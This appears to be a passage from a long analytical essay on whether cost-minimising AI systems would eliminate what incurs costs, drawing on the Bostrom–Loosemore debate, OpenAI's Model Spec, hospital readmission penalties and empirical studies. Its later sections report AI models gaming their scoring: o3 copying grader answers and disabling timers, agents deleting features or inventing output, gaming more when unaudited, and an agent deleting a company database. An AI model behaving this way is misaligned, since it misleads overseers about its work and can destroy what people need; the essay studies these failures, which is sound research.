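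Loosemore's best answer is *checking code*, a part of the program that compares the objective with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called this an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with the code might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone before asking. The two men seem to have different programs in mind. If approval adds to the machine's score, it could raise the score by rewiring the programmers' brains, whereas a side constraint to ask first would forbid this until they had agreed to it.

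Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, gave the reply its best-known form in a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". He argued that programmers have to write the objective before they fully understand what they want. The finished machine may understand it much better than they do, but it acts on what they wrote. They could tell it to adopt their real intentions once it is clever enough to know them, but they would have to write that instruction too, and could get it wrong in the same way.

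### What selects the action

Both sides can agree that the system can infer what the manager meant, so they disagree about how it would use that knowledge. Imagine two fleet programs with the same information. The first turns the request into a formula, total spending over the year, and picks the plan with the lowest figure. The second predicts whether the manager, knowing all the facts, would accept each plan as an answer to the request, and picks the one the manager would like best. Both predict that the manager would be furious if the vans were scrapped. The second program therefore rejects that plan, while the first uses the prediction to schedule the scrapping for a day when the manager is away.

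Bostrom's argument applies to the first program and Loosemore's to the second. A company could make either extremely capable, so it can't tell from capability alone which one it has built.

Loosemore's claim that the first kind of machine would redesign itself is harder to defend. If the first program turned itself into the second, its bill for the year would rise by the same £290,250, so the change would be a mistake by its own score. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts a little more cautiously that the machine would make itself "less unstable, and (probably) safer", but a stable machine can still minimise the wrong thing.

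The second program isn't guaranteed to be safe either, because it depends on a prediction about the manager, which can be wrong. The words "knowing all the facts" also matter, because without them the program could get the manager's acceptance by leaving the sale out of the monthly report.

### What training produces

Both programs also choose by a rule that somebody designed. Developers train most modern systems instead, and a trained system may not pursue the objective used to train it.

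Alex Turner argued in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that a network trained by reinforcement learning may pick up habits that earned reward without acquiring the aim of earning it. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, strengthening whatever led to a high score.

Suppose the van firm trains a program in a simulator that always has ten vans and no scrapyard. The reward is minus the daily cost, and the program learns to shorten routes and switch off idling engines. The firm then gives it access to the real accounts, which would let it sell the fleet. It might keep shortening routes, or it might have learned to lower the cost by any available means and so sell the vans. Its record in the simulator could be the same either way.

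Antoine Maier, Aude Maier and Tom David generalise the point in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that training produces a model that satisfies its objective, and they identify three sources of error that make it false in practice:

- *Approximation error:* a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best possible behaviour.
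- *Estimation error:* the network learns from a limited sample or a simulator, which differs from the world it will work in.
- *Optimisation error:* training stops before it finds the best network for that sample, often deliberately.

These errors add up to the gap between the trained system's score and the best possible score. The paper treats each as zero or more. In fact the optimisation error can be negative, although the total can't, because stopping training early sometimes keeps a network from learning the quirks of its sample.

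A program that saves 15 per cent by shortening routes still leaves the bill £290,250 above the lowest possible, which would be reached by scrapping every van. That gap is probably almost all estimation error, because the simulator did not include the option of scrapping vans. The manager should be delighted with the program, even though it fails badly at the objective as written.

This weakens the prediction of literal elimination, but the program's errors might not help the manager. A program that falls slightly short of the minimum might scrap nine vans and keep one.

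Estimation error can produce something like elimination even when the objective is right. *Take Goodhart Seriously* gives the example of a vision model that learns to associate insects with foliage and fails when an insect appears against an unusual background. Similarly, suppose the firm trains a program to maximise profit, using records from a year in which the firm sent out all ten vans only during snowstorms, when it lost money. The program might conclude that sending out fewer vans raises profit, and leave half the fleet in the yard all summer. Collecting more records would help, but many rules fit any finite set of examples, and most of them are wrong somewhere.

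Maier, Maier and David conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimise, by stopping training early or restricting the model's size. They think it plausible that further optimisation eventually becomes harmful without such a limit. Their main reason is that nobody can measure the relevant errors in advance, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't show that disaster is likely.

### Barnett's challenge

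The first fleet program is old-fashioned compared with a language model, which doesn't need someone to write a new formula for each request. The model interprets "keep van spending to a minimum" in the context of the whole conversation, after training on a vast amount of text in which people who say such things still want their vans. It would normally suggest better routes and cheaper insurance.

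In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that some people at MIRI should change their minds because GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, generally did what users intended and gave sensible answers to moral questions. His argument concerned what MIRI called the value identification problem, the task of specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. He did not claim that MIRI had expected machines to misunderstand people. A model that reliably answers questions about human values is more useful than one that merely understands them and might lie or keep quiet, because its designers can describe an outcome and get back a judgement. Barnett thought GPT-4 was approaching an average person's reliability at this, and that MIRI had expected it to be difficult even apart from the problem of making a machine care about the answer.

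The record partly supports Barnett. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse has a magic broom fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. In an older parable by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at tasks like filling the cauldron.

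According to Barnett, MIRI replied that the argument had always been about making a machine care. Soares remembered people saying that of course an AI would be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value. But Bensinger conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language so well so early. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of the remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, machines would have learned to understand instructions too late for anyone to use that ability to make them safe.

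The discussion did not settle much. Seth Herd, who reviewed the post a year later, called it extremely important but badly executed, and blamed its confrontational tone for the lack of progress. Another reviewer agreed with Barnett that opinion on LessWrong had changed. In 2007, people there had thought it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely, and by 2023 a language model had done it. Barnett accepted Herd's criticism and restated his claim more clearly. He wrote that people had feared a system that would carry out a flawed goal to the letter, but that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them, rather than only understanding what was meant.

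The restated claim seems right about ordinary requests, and it counts against anyone who expects a language model to close the swimming pool because of a badly worded memo. The suggestion that a model's judgement could serve as a powerful optimiser's objective is less convincing. Barnett says it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than an average person's. But the railway example from Cross and colleagues shows that average reliability is the wrong measure, because an optimiser searches for plans that the judgement gets wrong. An average person judges everyday plans well, but has never had to judge most of the plans a superintelligence could think of.

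Ordinary good behaviour also doesn't show which of the two fleet programs a model resembles. METR, which evaluates AI models, has found that they can recognise a user's intention and still ignore it.

A model may not need exactly the right values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that following instructions safely leaves much more room for error than pursuing long-term goals does. The most important motivations are those that make a system reject options for going rogue. A fleet program's misunderstanding of the firm's purpose might do little harm if the program reliably refused to sell vans without permission.

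### OpenAI's 2026 Model Spec

Developers now try to train systems that resemble the second fleet program. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, says models must "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". They should understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where the instructions give no guidance. Instructions are ordinarily the clearest evidence of what people value, but the model should weigh them with other evidence.

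The new Spec, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, warns against two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases nobody anticipated. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry e-mail, the model may point out that they might regret it, but it may not treat its prediction of their regret as their decision. Likewise, if a manager who is closing the firm asks the model to sell every van, it should sell them, even though most managers would hate that.

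Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several examples from the Spec that concern money. In one, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and customer service says that only bereaved travellers are exempt. The instruction seems to allow the model to invent a death in the family, which might save the $150, but the model must instead admit that it has failed and ask whether the user will pay. In another, the model has permission to pay a supplier's regular bills below $5,000 without asking. It must still stop if the supplier's bank details change, because the user was not thinking of fraud when giving permission.

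The Spec combines interpretation with explicit limits. Before booking a business trip, the model has to propose limits, such as $4,000 and 24 hours, and it may not exceed them even when doing so would serve the user's interests. Because the limits constrain the model's actions directly, they hold even if it has misjudged what the user wants.

thezvi welcomes the longer discussion of the letter and spirit of instructions, but complains that many of the new examples are too easy, because several considerations all point to the same answer. The invented death seems to be a case of this, since lying about it would be wrong however one read the request. A harder case would be a manager at a struggling firm who writes "get van spending to zero by June". That could be an order to close down or an exaggerated plea for savings, and the sensible response is to ask. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, about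 an earlier version, doubts that "do what I mean" can be a complete answer, though it accepts that language models are good at it and that it helps.

The Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what its models do. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* says the revision followed closer scrutiny of AI after the Hugging Face break-in.

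### Observations that would separate the positions

OpenAI tests whether models obey the Spec by sampling a model's response to a prompt and having another model grade it. Such tests are useful, but they cannot settle the dispute, because a system that treated intentions only as a means to another goal would also give good answers whenever it predicted that it would be graded.

A better test would reward a model for following the instruction literally when it knows the manager wants something else. Researchers could ask the model what the manager wants to confirm that it knows, then give it a realistic chance to sell the vans, with a score based only on expenses. In half the trials, the model would have good reason to think that nobody would check. Suppose it sold the vans in 1 trial out of 100 when it expected an audit and in 40 out of 100 when it did not. That would favour Bostrom, because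 the model's knowledge of the manager's wishes would affect its plans mainly through the risk of getting caught. If sales were rare in both cases, and became rarer in more capable models, the result would favour Loosemore and Barnett.

Behavioural tests may never be enough, because Bostrom's machine might still pass them by behaving well until it was too powerful to stop. Researchers can sometimes change what a neural network represents internally, so a more direct experiment would be to make a model represent the manager as wanting to close the firm, without changing its estimate of costs or of the chance that anyone will interfere. If the model then sells the vans, it is choosing its action based on its understanding of the request. If it changes its plan only when the researchers alter its estimate of the costs or the chance of interference, it is following the written objective. A model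 running on habits from training might respond to neither change, and alter its plan only when the yard held a different number of vans from the simulator.

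## What institutions and AI systems with cost targets have done

Governments, hospitals and AI systems have all worked with figures that improve when something costly disappears. Sorting the ways such a figure can improve helps show whether elimination happens in practice. Someone may remove the costly work, as when a council closes its swimming pool, or alter the measurement, as when the pool's heating is charged to the library. In other cases neither happens, because staff have found a cheaper way to heat the water or because nobody was trying to cut costs.

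### Czech smokers

The Czech health ministry said that smoking cost the state more than it brought in, and the local unit of the tobacco company Philip Morris commissioned a reply. Arthur D. Little's *Public Finance Balance of Smoking in the Czech Republic* (2000) concluded that smoking had left public finances 5,815 million korunas (about $147 million) better off in 1999. It counted among the gains what the state saved because smokers died early, which comes to about 54,000 korunas for each of the 22,000 deaths a year it attributed to smoking.

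The report became public in July 2001. CNN's *Morris study blasted* (2001) quoted an anti-smoking campaigner who called this "a real scary logic on which to base policy". In a press release from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the Czech doctor Eva Kralikova said the same logic would have the government kill everyone on the day they retired.

The consultants' central estimates, rounded to the nearest million, were these:

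| Item | Million korunas |
|---|---|
| Tobacco taxes and duties | +20,270 |
| Health care, pensions and housing saved through early deaths | +1,193 |
| Treating illness caused by smoking | −12,564 |
| Sick leave | −1,667 |
| Income tax lost through early deaths | −1,367 |
| Fires | −49 |
| Balance | +5,815 |

Nearly all the gain comes from tax, and as Arthur D. Little pointed out, the balance would be positive even without any savings from early deaths. The table lists both 1,193 million korunas saved through early deaths and 1,367 million lost in income tax, so on these estimates the deaths left the state about 174 million korunas worse off. The lost tax is very uncertain, ranging from zero to 2,807 million korunas, so the deaths could instead have left the state better off.

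Kralikova's choice of date therefore made financial sense for the state. If people were killed at retirement, the state would lose no income tax and would save their whole pension, although it would lose the tobacco tax they would have gone on paying.

The consultants' calculation counted some deaths as savings, but nobody was using it to choose between plans, and nobody shortened a life to improve the result. The consultants wrote that nobody could judge from their figures whether smoking was good or bad, and Philip Morris denied suggesting that smoking benefited society.

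### What a long life costs

*Lifetime Medical Costs of Obesity* (van Baal, Polder and colleagues, 2008) covers a similar question for health care alone. It reports a Dutch simulation of three groups of 1,000 people from the age of 20 until everyone had died. One group smoked all their lives, one was obese and never smoked, and a healthy group was not obese and never smoked. The healthy group cost the least per person per year at every age, but over a whole lifetime it cost the most and the smokers cost the least.

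This is because healthy people live longer and go on to develop other illnesses. *Does Preventing Obesity Lead to Reduced Health-Care Costs?* (McPherson, 2008) reports that life expectancy at age 20 was five years shorter for the obese group and seven years shorter for the smokers.

As with the vans, minimising a total and minimising a rate lead to different plans. A minister who wanted the lowest annual cost per living person would try to prevent smoking, but one who wanted the lowest cost per lifetime would leave smokers alone. The time horizon also matters, because early deaths save more money the further ahead the minister looks. If all the smokers had lived healthily instead, health spending would have been lower for about 50 years and higher after that. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, preventing smoking in the group of 1,000 would add €7.1 million to health spending, even if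 prevention itself were free. At 4 per cent it would add €3.4 million, and above about 5.7 per cent it would save money.

Van Baal and colleagues found the same order of the three groups under all seven alternative sets of assumptions they tried. But they counted only health care costs, and they warn that other costs, such as lost work, could be larger.

Other research has found that obese people and smokers have higher lifetime costs than healthier people. An earlier American study found that obesity raised lifetime medical costs, though it only included costs up to age 85, which leaves out expensive years that healthy people are more likely to reach. *Impact of Healthy Lifestyle Factors on Life Expectancy* estimates lifetime spending at $60,395 for smokers and $58,821 for non-smokers. Kralikova made the same objection to the Philip Morris report, telling Radio Prague in *Controversial Philip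 Morris report* that, according to a World Bank publication, a smoker's shorter life costs more in health care than a non-smoker's longer one.

The premise about the price of removal matters here too. Death ends spending on a person's treatment, but people usually need some treatment before they die, and an early death from an expensive disease can cost more than many years of fairly good health. Whether early death saves money therefore seems to depend on the country, the disease and what the accounts include.

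Van Baal and colleagues argue that prevention, like any other care, has to be worth its cost but need not save money. They therefore reject the expense argument's premise that only cost counts, and they do not treat their result as a reason to stop preventing smoking or obesity.

### A penalty that counts returns but not deaths

American hospitals are a better test because they had a real target, backed by financial penalties. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, spends billions of dollars a year on patients who return to hospital soon after leaving. A 2010 law created the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which from October 2012 fined hospitals if too many patients came back within 30 days, starting with those treated for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. *Impact on hospital ranking of basing readmission measures on a composite endpoint* (Glance,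 Li and Dick, 2017) reports that a hospital could lose up to 3 per cent of its Medicare payments, and that two-thirds of hospitals paid a total of $428 million in 2014–15.

A patient who dies cannot be readmitted, so deaths can lower a hospital's readmission rate. Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients. Twenty are frail and have a 50 per cent chance of returning, and the other 80 have a 10 per cent chance. If everyone survives, the expected readmission rate is 18 per cent. If ten of the frail patients die before they leave, the hospital discharges 90 people and expects 13 of them back, a rate of about 14 per cent. If the same ten die at home the day after discharge, they still count as discharged, and the rate is 13 per cent. Glance and colleagues call this advantage the "death bonus".

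A patient who dies can't be readmitted, so a death can improve a hospital's readmission rate. One study of 344,565 admissions to 204 hospitals in New York State tested a measure that would reduce this advantage by counting either a death or a readmission as a failure. Of the 164 hospitals that looked average on readmissions alone, 23 became high performers on the combined measure and 11 became low performers. However, the data recorded only deaths in hospital, so a hospital would still have benefited from a patient's death at home.

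### Whether more patients died

The formula contains a death bonus, but researchers using much the same Medicare records have reached different conclusions about whether deaths rose after the penalties.

Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, compared four periods between 2005 and 2015, covering 8.3 million hospital stays. The share of heart failure patients who died within 30 days of discharge had already risen by 0.27 percentage points between the two periods before the programme, then rose by 0.49 points after the announcement and another 0.52 points after the fines began. Each later rise was about a quarter of a point larger than the first, or one more death in every 400 discharges. Deaths after pneumonia also rose faster than before, while deaths after heart attacks fell after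 the announcement.

The extra deaths were mainly among people who had not been readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away patients who needed a bed. But when Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of *admission* instead, they found no significant increase for any of the three conditions after the fines began. They concluded that more research was needed to tell whether the policy had caused the rise.

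The results from a smaller registry of 115,245 heart failure patients are more alarming. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 per cent before the programme to 8.6 per cent once fines were in force, and deaths within a year rose from 31.3 to 36.3 per cent. The review *Hospital value-based payment programs and disparity in the United States* lists another study, of 124,287 records, in which heart failure deaths rose during the penalty phase. Such comparisons cannot easily separate the effect of the fines from that of other changes at the time.

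Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality*, checked whether monthly trends in readmissions and deaths changed when the government announced the programme in 2010 or when the fines began. Readmissions after heart failure were flat until the announcement, then fell by 0.085 percentage points a month. Deaths after discharge for heart failure had started to rise in 2007, three years before the announcement, and their trend did not change significantly at either date. Deaths after discharge for pneumonia followed the same pattern, while those after heart attacks stayed level throughout.

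This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't exclude a small one. After the announcement, heart failure deaths rose faster by an estimated 0.006 points a month (confidence interval −0.002 to 0.015). At the upper end of that range, the increase would have been 0.45 points greater over the 30 months before the fines began. The result could therefore be consistent with an effect of the size that Wadhera and colleagues report.

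Some of the rise may also come from a change in where people die. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of heart failure patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3 to 3.5 per cent, while the share who died within 30 days of leaving rose from 7.4 to 9.2 per cent. If hospitals send dying patients home sooner, more deaths happen after discharge without any increase in the total. That can't be the whole explanation, because the combined share still rose from 12.7 to 13.6 per cent. But Khera and colleagues also found that heart failure patients were becoming sicker over those years.

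*Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta, 2021) used a stronger design, comparing hospitals that had more reason to fear the fines with hospitals that had less, during the same years. The pressure reduced both readmissions and deaths from heart attacks. The working-paper version associates the programme with 5 per cent fewer readmissions and a 3 per cent fall in deaths within 30 days. For heart attack patients, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* found that deaths among black patients fell about 1.5 points below the earlier trend, while deaths among white patients stayed close to it.

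The fines probably did not increase deaths after heart attacks, but it remains unclear whether they did after heart failure or pneumonia. None of these studies shows that anyone let a patient die to improve a readmission rate, though death rates can't show motive. A hospital could improve its rate without any deaths, because declining to admit a returning patient avoided a readmission whether or not the patient recovered. Any extra deaths would then be a side effect of refusing care, whereas in R. N. Smart's story killing people is what lowers the total.

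### How hospitals lowered the figure

Gupta attributes about half of the fall in hospital readmissions to better care and the rest to hospitals becoming more selective about which returning patients they admitted. Selective admission reduces costs by removing the work that incurs them.

*Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in the records of 9.9 million patients. The programme was associated with a 1.4 per cent fall in readmissions among recently discharged patients who came back through the emergency department. The fall was 1.2 per cent even for complaints that usually call for admission, so some of the avoided admissions were probably necessary.

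The fall in recorded readmissions also partly reflected how hospital stays were classified. A hospital can keep a patient on a ward "for observation", which Medicare classes as outpatient care even when the treatment is the same as for an admitted patient. Observation stays therefore count neither as first admissions nor as readmissions. Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays*, studied 8.9 million hospital stays. Readmissions for the penalised conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points on the official definition, but by only 0.66 points when observation stays were included. The second figure was slightly smaller than the fall for conditions that carried no fine.

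That does not prove that hospitals relabelled patients to escape the fines. Medicare had also been refusing to pay for short admissions, which gave hospitals another reason to prefer observation. *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* found that after the fines began, observation stays grew only very slightly faster for the penalised conditions than for others. Sabbatini and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of measurement, since the readmission rate misses a growing share of hospital care. *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, the official rate still left out patients who returned only for observation or emergency care.

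### Program repair

Hospital managers care about patients, fear lawsuits and need the income that patients bring. Early search programs had no such constraints, and some eliminated the work that incurred the costs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2020) describes many such incidents.

Two of the incidents concern software that repairs other software. The repair software makes random changes to a faulty program, runs tests and keeps the versions with the fewest errors. In one case the faulty program was meant to sort lists of numbers, and the tests checked whether any numbers in the output were out of order. The search settled on a version that did no sorting and always returned an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the error count was zero, just as the van firm's bill is zero when it has no vans.

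In the other case, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, which changed the measurement without fixing the program. With no answers to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect marks to that version and to the others.

These are old results from searches that had no representation of what sorting is for. They show that eliminating whatever incurs a cost can score best and that a search can find this solution, but not whether a system that understands the task would do the same.

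### Tasks scored by running time

Language models understand such tasks at least well enough to describe what the designer wanted. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes reward hacking by models that METR gave automatically scored programming tasks. *Reward hacking*, also called *specification gaming*, means scoring well on the stated measure in a way its designer did not want. Most of METR's examples come from o3, a 2025 OpenAI model.

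Two of the tasks come close to minimising expenses, with running time as the expense and the computation as what incurs it. The table gives METR's counts for these two and for three tasks scored in other ways.

| Task | Gamed runs | What o3 did | Sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | Prepared the answer in advance, so the timed script had little to do | Work removed |
| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | Overwrote the timer or copied the grader's answer | Measurement altered or work removed |
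| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | Replaced the scoring function or looked for leaked solutions | Measurement altered or neither |
| Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | Stored the hidden data in an extra field | Neither |
| File Recovery | 2 of 6 | Ignored the C template and wrote in Python | Neither |

In one run, o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel (a small program that runs on a graphics chip) to add up numbers. Its code skipped the addition by searching the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already worked out, and returning that. It also altered the measurement by switching off a setting that the grader needed to time the calculation properly.

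The LLM Foundry task is the closest thing to elimination in METR's results. The model receives a script that trains a language model further, and it has to make the script run faster. Training takes up the running time. The designers anticipated the obvious failure and added a side constraint that the finished model be almost identical to a reference copy. But copying the reference meets that constraint perfectly and needs no training. The constraint applied only to the finished model, so it didn't rule out skipping the training that the task was meant to speed up.

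The score also had no lower bound, which LeCun sees as a protection. It was the logarithm of the running time in seconds, which can fall without limit as the time approaches zero. Cutting one second to a tenth improves the score exactly as much as cutting 1,000 seconds to 100, so savings that are trivial in seconds still count in the score.

METR tested different instructions, with 20 runs for each wording. Under the original wording, o3 planned to game the LLM Foundry task in 80 per cent of runs. The rate was 95 per cent when METR asked it to use only methods that the designer probably intended, and 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat". It was 70 per cent when METR asked it not to reward hack, and the same with a story about researchers who needed the code to fight Alzheimer's disease. Ten percentage points is only two runs, so the differences between these wordings mean little, but the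 rate was high under all of them.

After o3 planned to copy the grader's answer, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. Ignorance of the user's intention therefore does not explain the plan, which is relevant to the debate over literal reading.

In a small replication of the LLM Foundry experiment, o3 gamed the task in all ten runs. Telling it explicitly that it could not just copy the reference model made no difference. Warning it that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten, too large a drop to attribute to chance. The gaming returned when the task was reworded as a casual request from a colleague. o3 may have avoided copying only when copying might lose it the score, or it may have inferred from the word "disqualification" what sort of contest it was in. Ten runs per wording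 are too few to tell which explanation is right.

The rates also varied between sets of tasks. o3 gamed 39 of 128 runs (30 per cent) on the research tasks that include LLM Foundry and the kernel, but 8 of 1,087 (0.7 per cent) on a larger set of mostly ordinary software tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have gamed the research tasks more often because it could read the whole scoring function, and that those tasks may also have been harder. Both figures could be too low, because METR's methods for finding suspicious runs missed some.

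People given the same tasks and offered cash for high scores almost never did this. METR knows of one case, although a few people used the simpler method of starting their clock late.

Later work found similar behaviour. Shetty and Jain (2025) examined GSO, a set of tasks that require an agent to make real software run faster. They report agents that exploited the scoring system, tuned the code to the particular tests, or removed features to fake a gain in speed. Removing features is a plain case of elimination, because a program that does less usually finishes sooner. *EvilGenie* (2025) tested three commercial coding agents and observed explicit reward hacking by two of them, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It also found that adding hidden tests, a common safeguard, caught little that a language model acting as judge had missed.

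Saxena, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents and found that leading models, given only the task description, could pass 323 of them (16 per cent) without doing the work. They propose a loop in which one model looks for ways to cheat, a second patches the scoring code and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. Dantzig did much the same by hand when he limited the vinegar and then the bouillon cubes.

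### Eight settings in 2026

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports the widest test so far, with eight settings, five of which involve no programming. Every leading model tested gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest overall rate of gaming, and Anthropic's Claude models had the lowest.

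None of the settings involves an instruction to cut expenses, but several resemble the hospital cases. In one, a customer service agent has to give each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry, which changes who is counted. In another, a sales agent has to meet a quota on the last day of the quarter but has too few genuine sales. It can meet the quota only by recording sales that break the rules, such as one that belongs to a colleague.

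The agent is under pressure to game the quota because no honest plan reaches it, as with the manager who asks for £80 a day when the cheapest van costs £85. The pressure does not come from a goal of selling as much as possible, since the agent can stop once it meets the quota.

In a third setting, the agent has several texts to work on, but one of the files is empty. A scoring script, which the agent can read, checks only that every answer exists and has the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the script and then invented a summary of the missing article. This seems to fit neither kind of case, since there was no work to remove and the script ran unchanged.

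Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four models with later versions that had been trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. The later version gamed more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others. Part of the increase is due to ability, because some earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also can't tell how much comes from cheating that training happened to reward and how much from the style of reasoning itself. Giving a finished model more room to reason had a weaker effect. All the models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for half of them the difference was within the margin of error.

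Two remedies reduced gaming. The first was telling the model to skip a task it could not do. With the empty file, this reduced gaming to 7 per cent for Grok 4 and below 3 per cent for every other model, though it worked less well in the programming settings. The second was forbidding the particular trick, which brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting and lowered the average for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low.

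The second remedy works only if designers know the trick in advance, which they usually don't, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge. The first remedy, which doesn't require that knowledge, would mean letting an expense minimiser report that it cannot reach the savings target while keeping the vans running.

### Keeping a quantity in range

Roland Pihlakas and colleagues tested a milder kind of instruction in *BioBlue* (2025). They asked language models to keep a quantity near a set level, or to balance several quantities at once, in long, simple simulations. The models generally understood the goal and did well for many steps. Later they often drifted, and some kept increasing one quantity while neglecting the rest.

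Unlike Armstrong's widget machine, these models stopped following the target. They neither eliminated anything costly nor tampered with the measurement, so the result is not an example of either behaviour. It does suggest that a language model given a bounded objective in its instructions may no longer be following it after a long run.

### Destruction for other reasons

In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS while trying to clear an error with its login credentials. The deletion destroyed data that people needed, but the agent had no instruction to reduce expenses, and any saving on storage played no part in its choice. The incident is therefore not an example of an AI system eliminating something to cut costs.

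No published case seems to show an agent that was told to cut costs removing something people still needed because doing so lowered the bill. The closest examples are the runs in which o3 skipped the training it was supposed to speed up, and those in which GSO agents removed features. Both were tests in which the aim was to reduce computing time rather than spending.

The absence of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare. Few companies have let an agent cut spending without someone's approval, so there have been few chances for such a case to occur. Cases could also go unrecognised. If an agent trimming a firm's cloud bill shut down a server that customers were using, the firm might record an outage, restore the server and never publish the agent's instructions.
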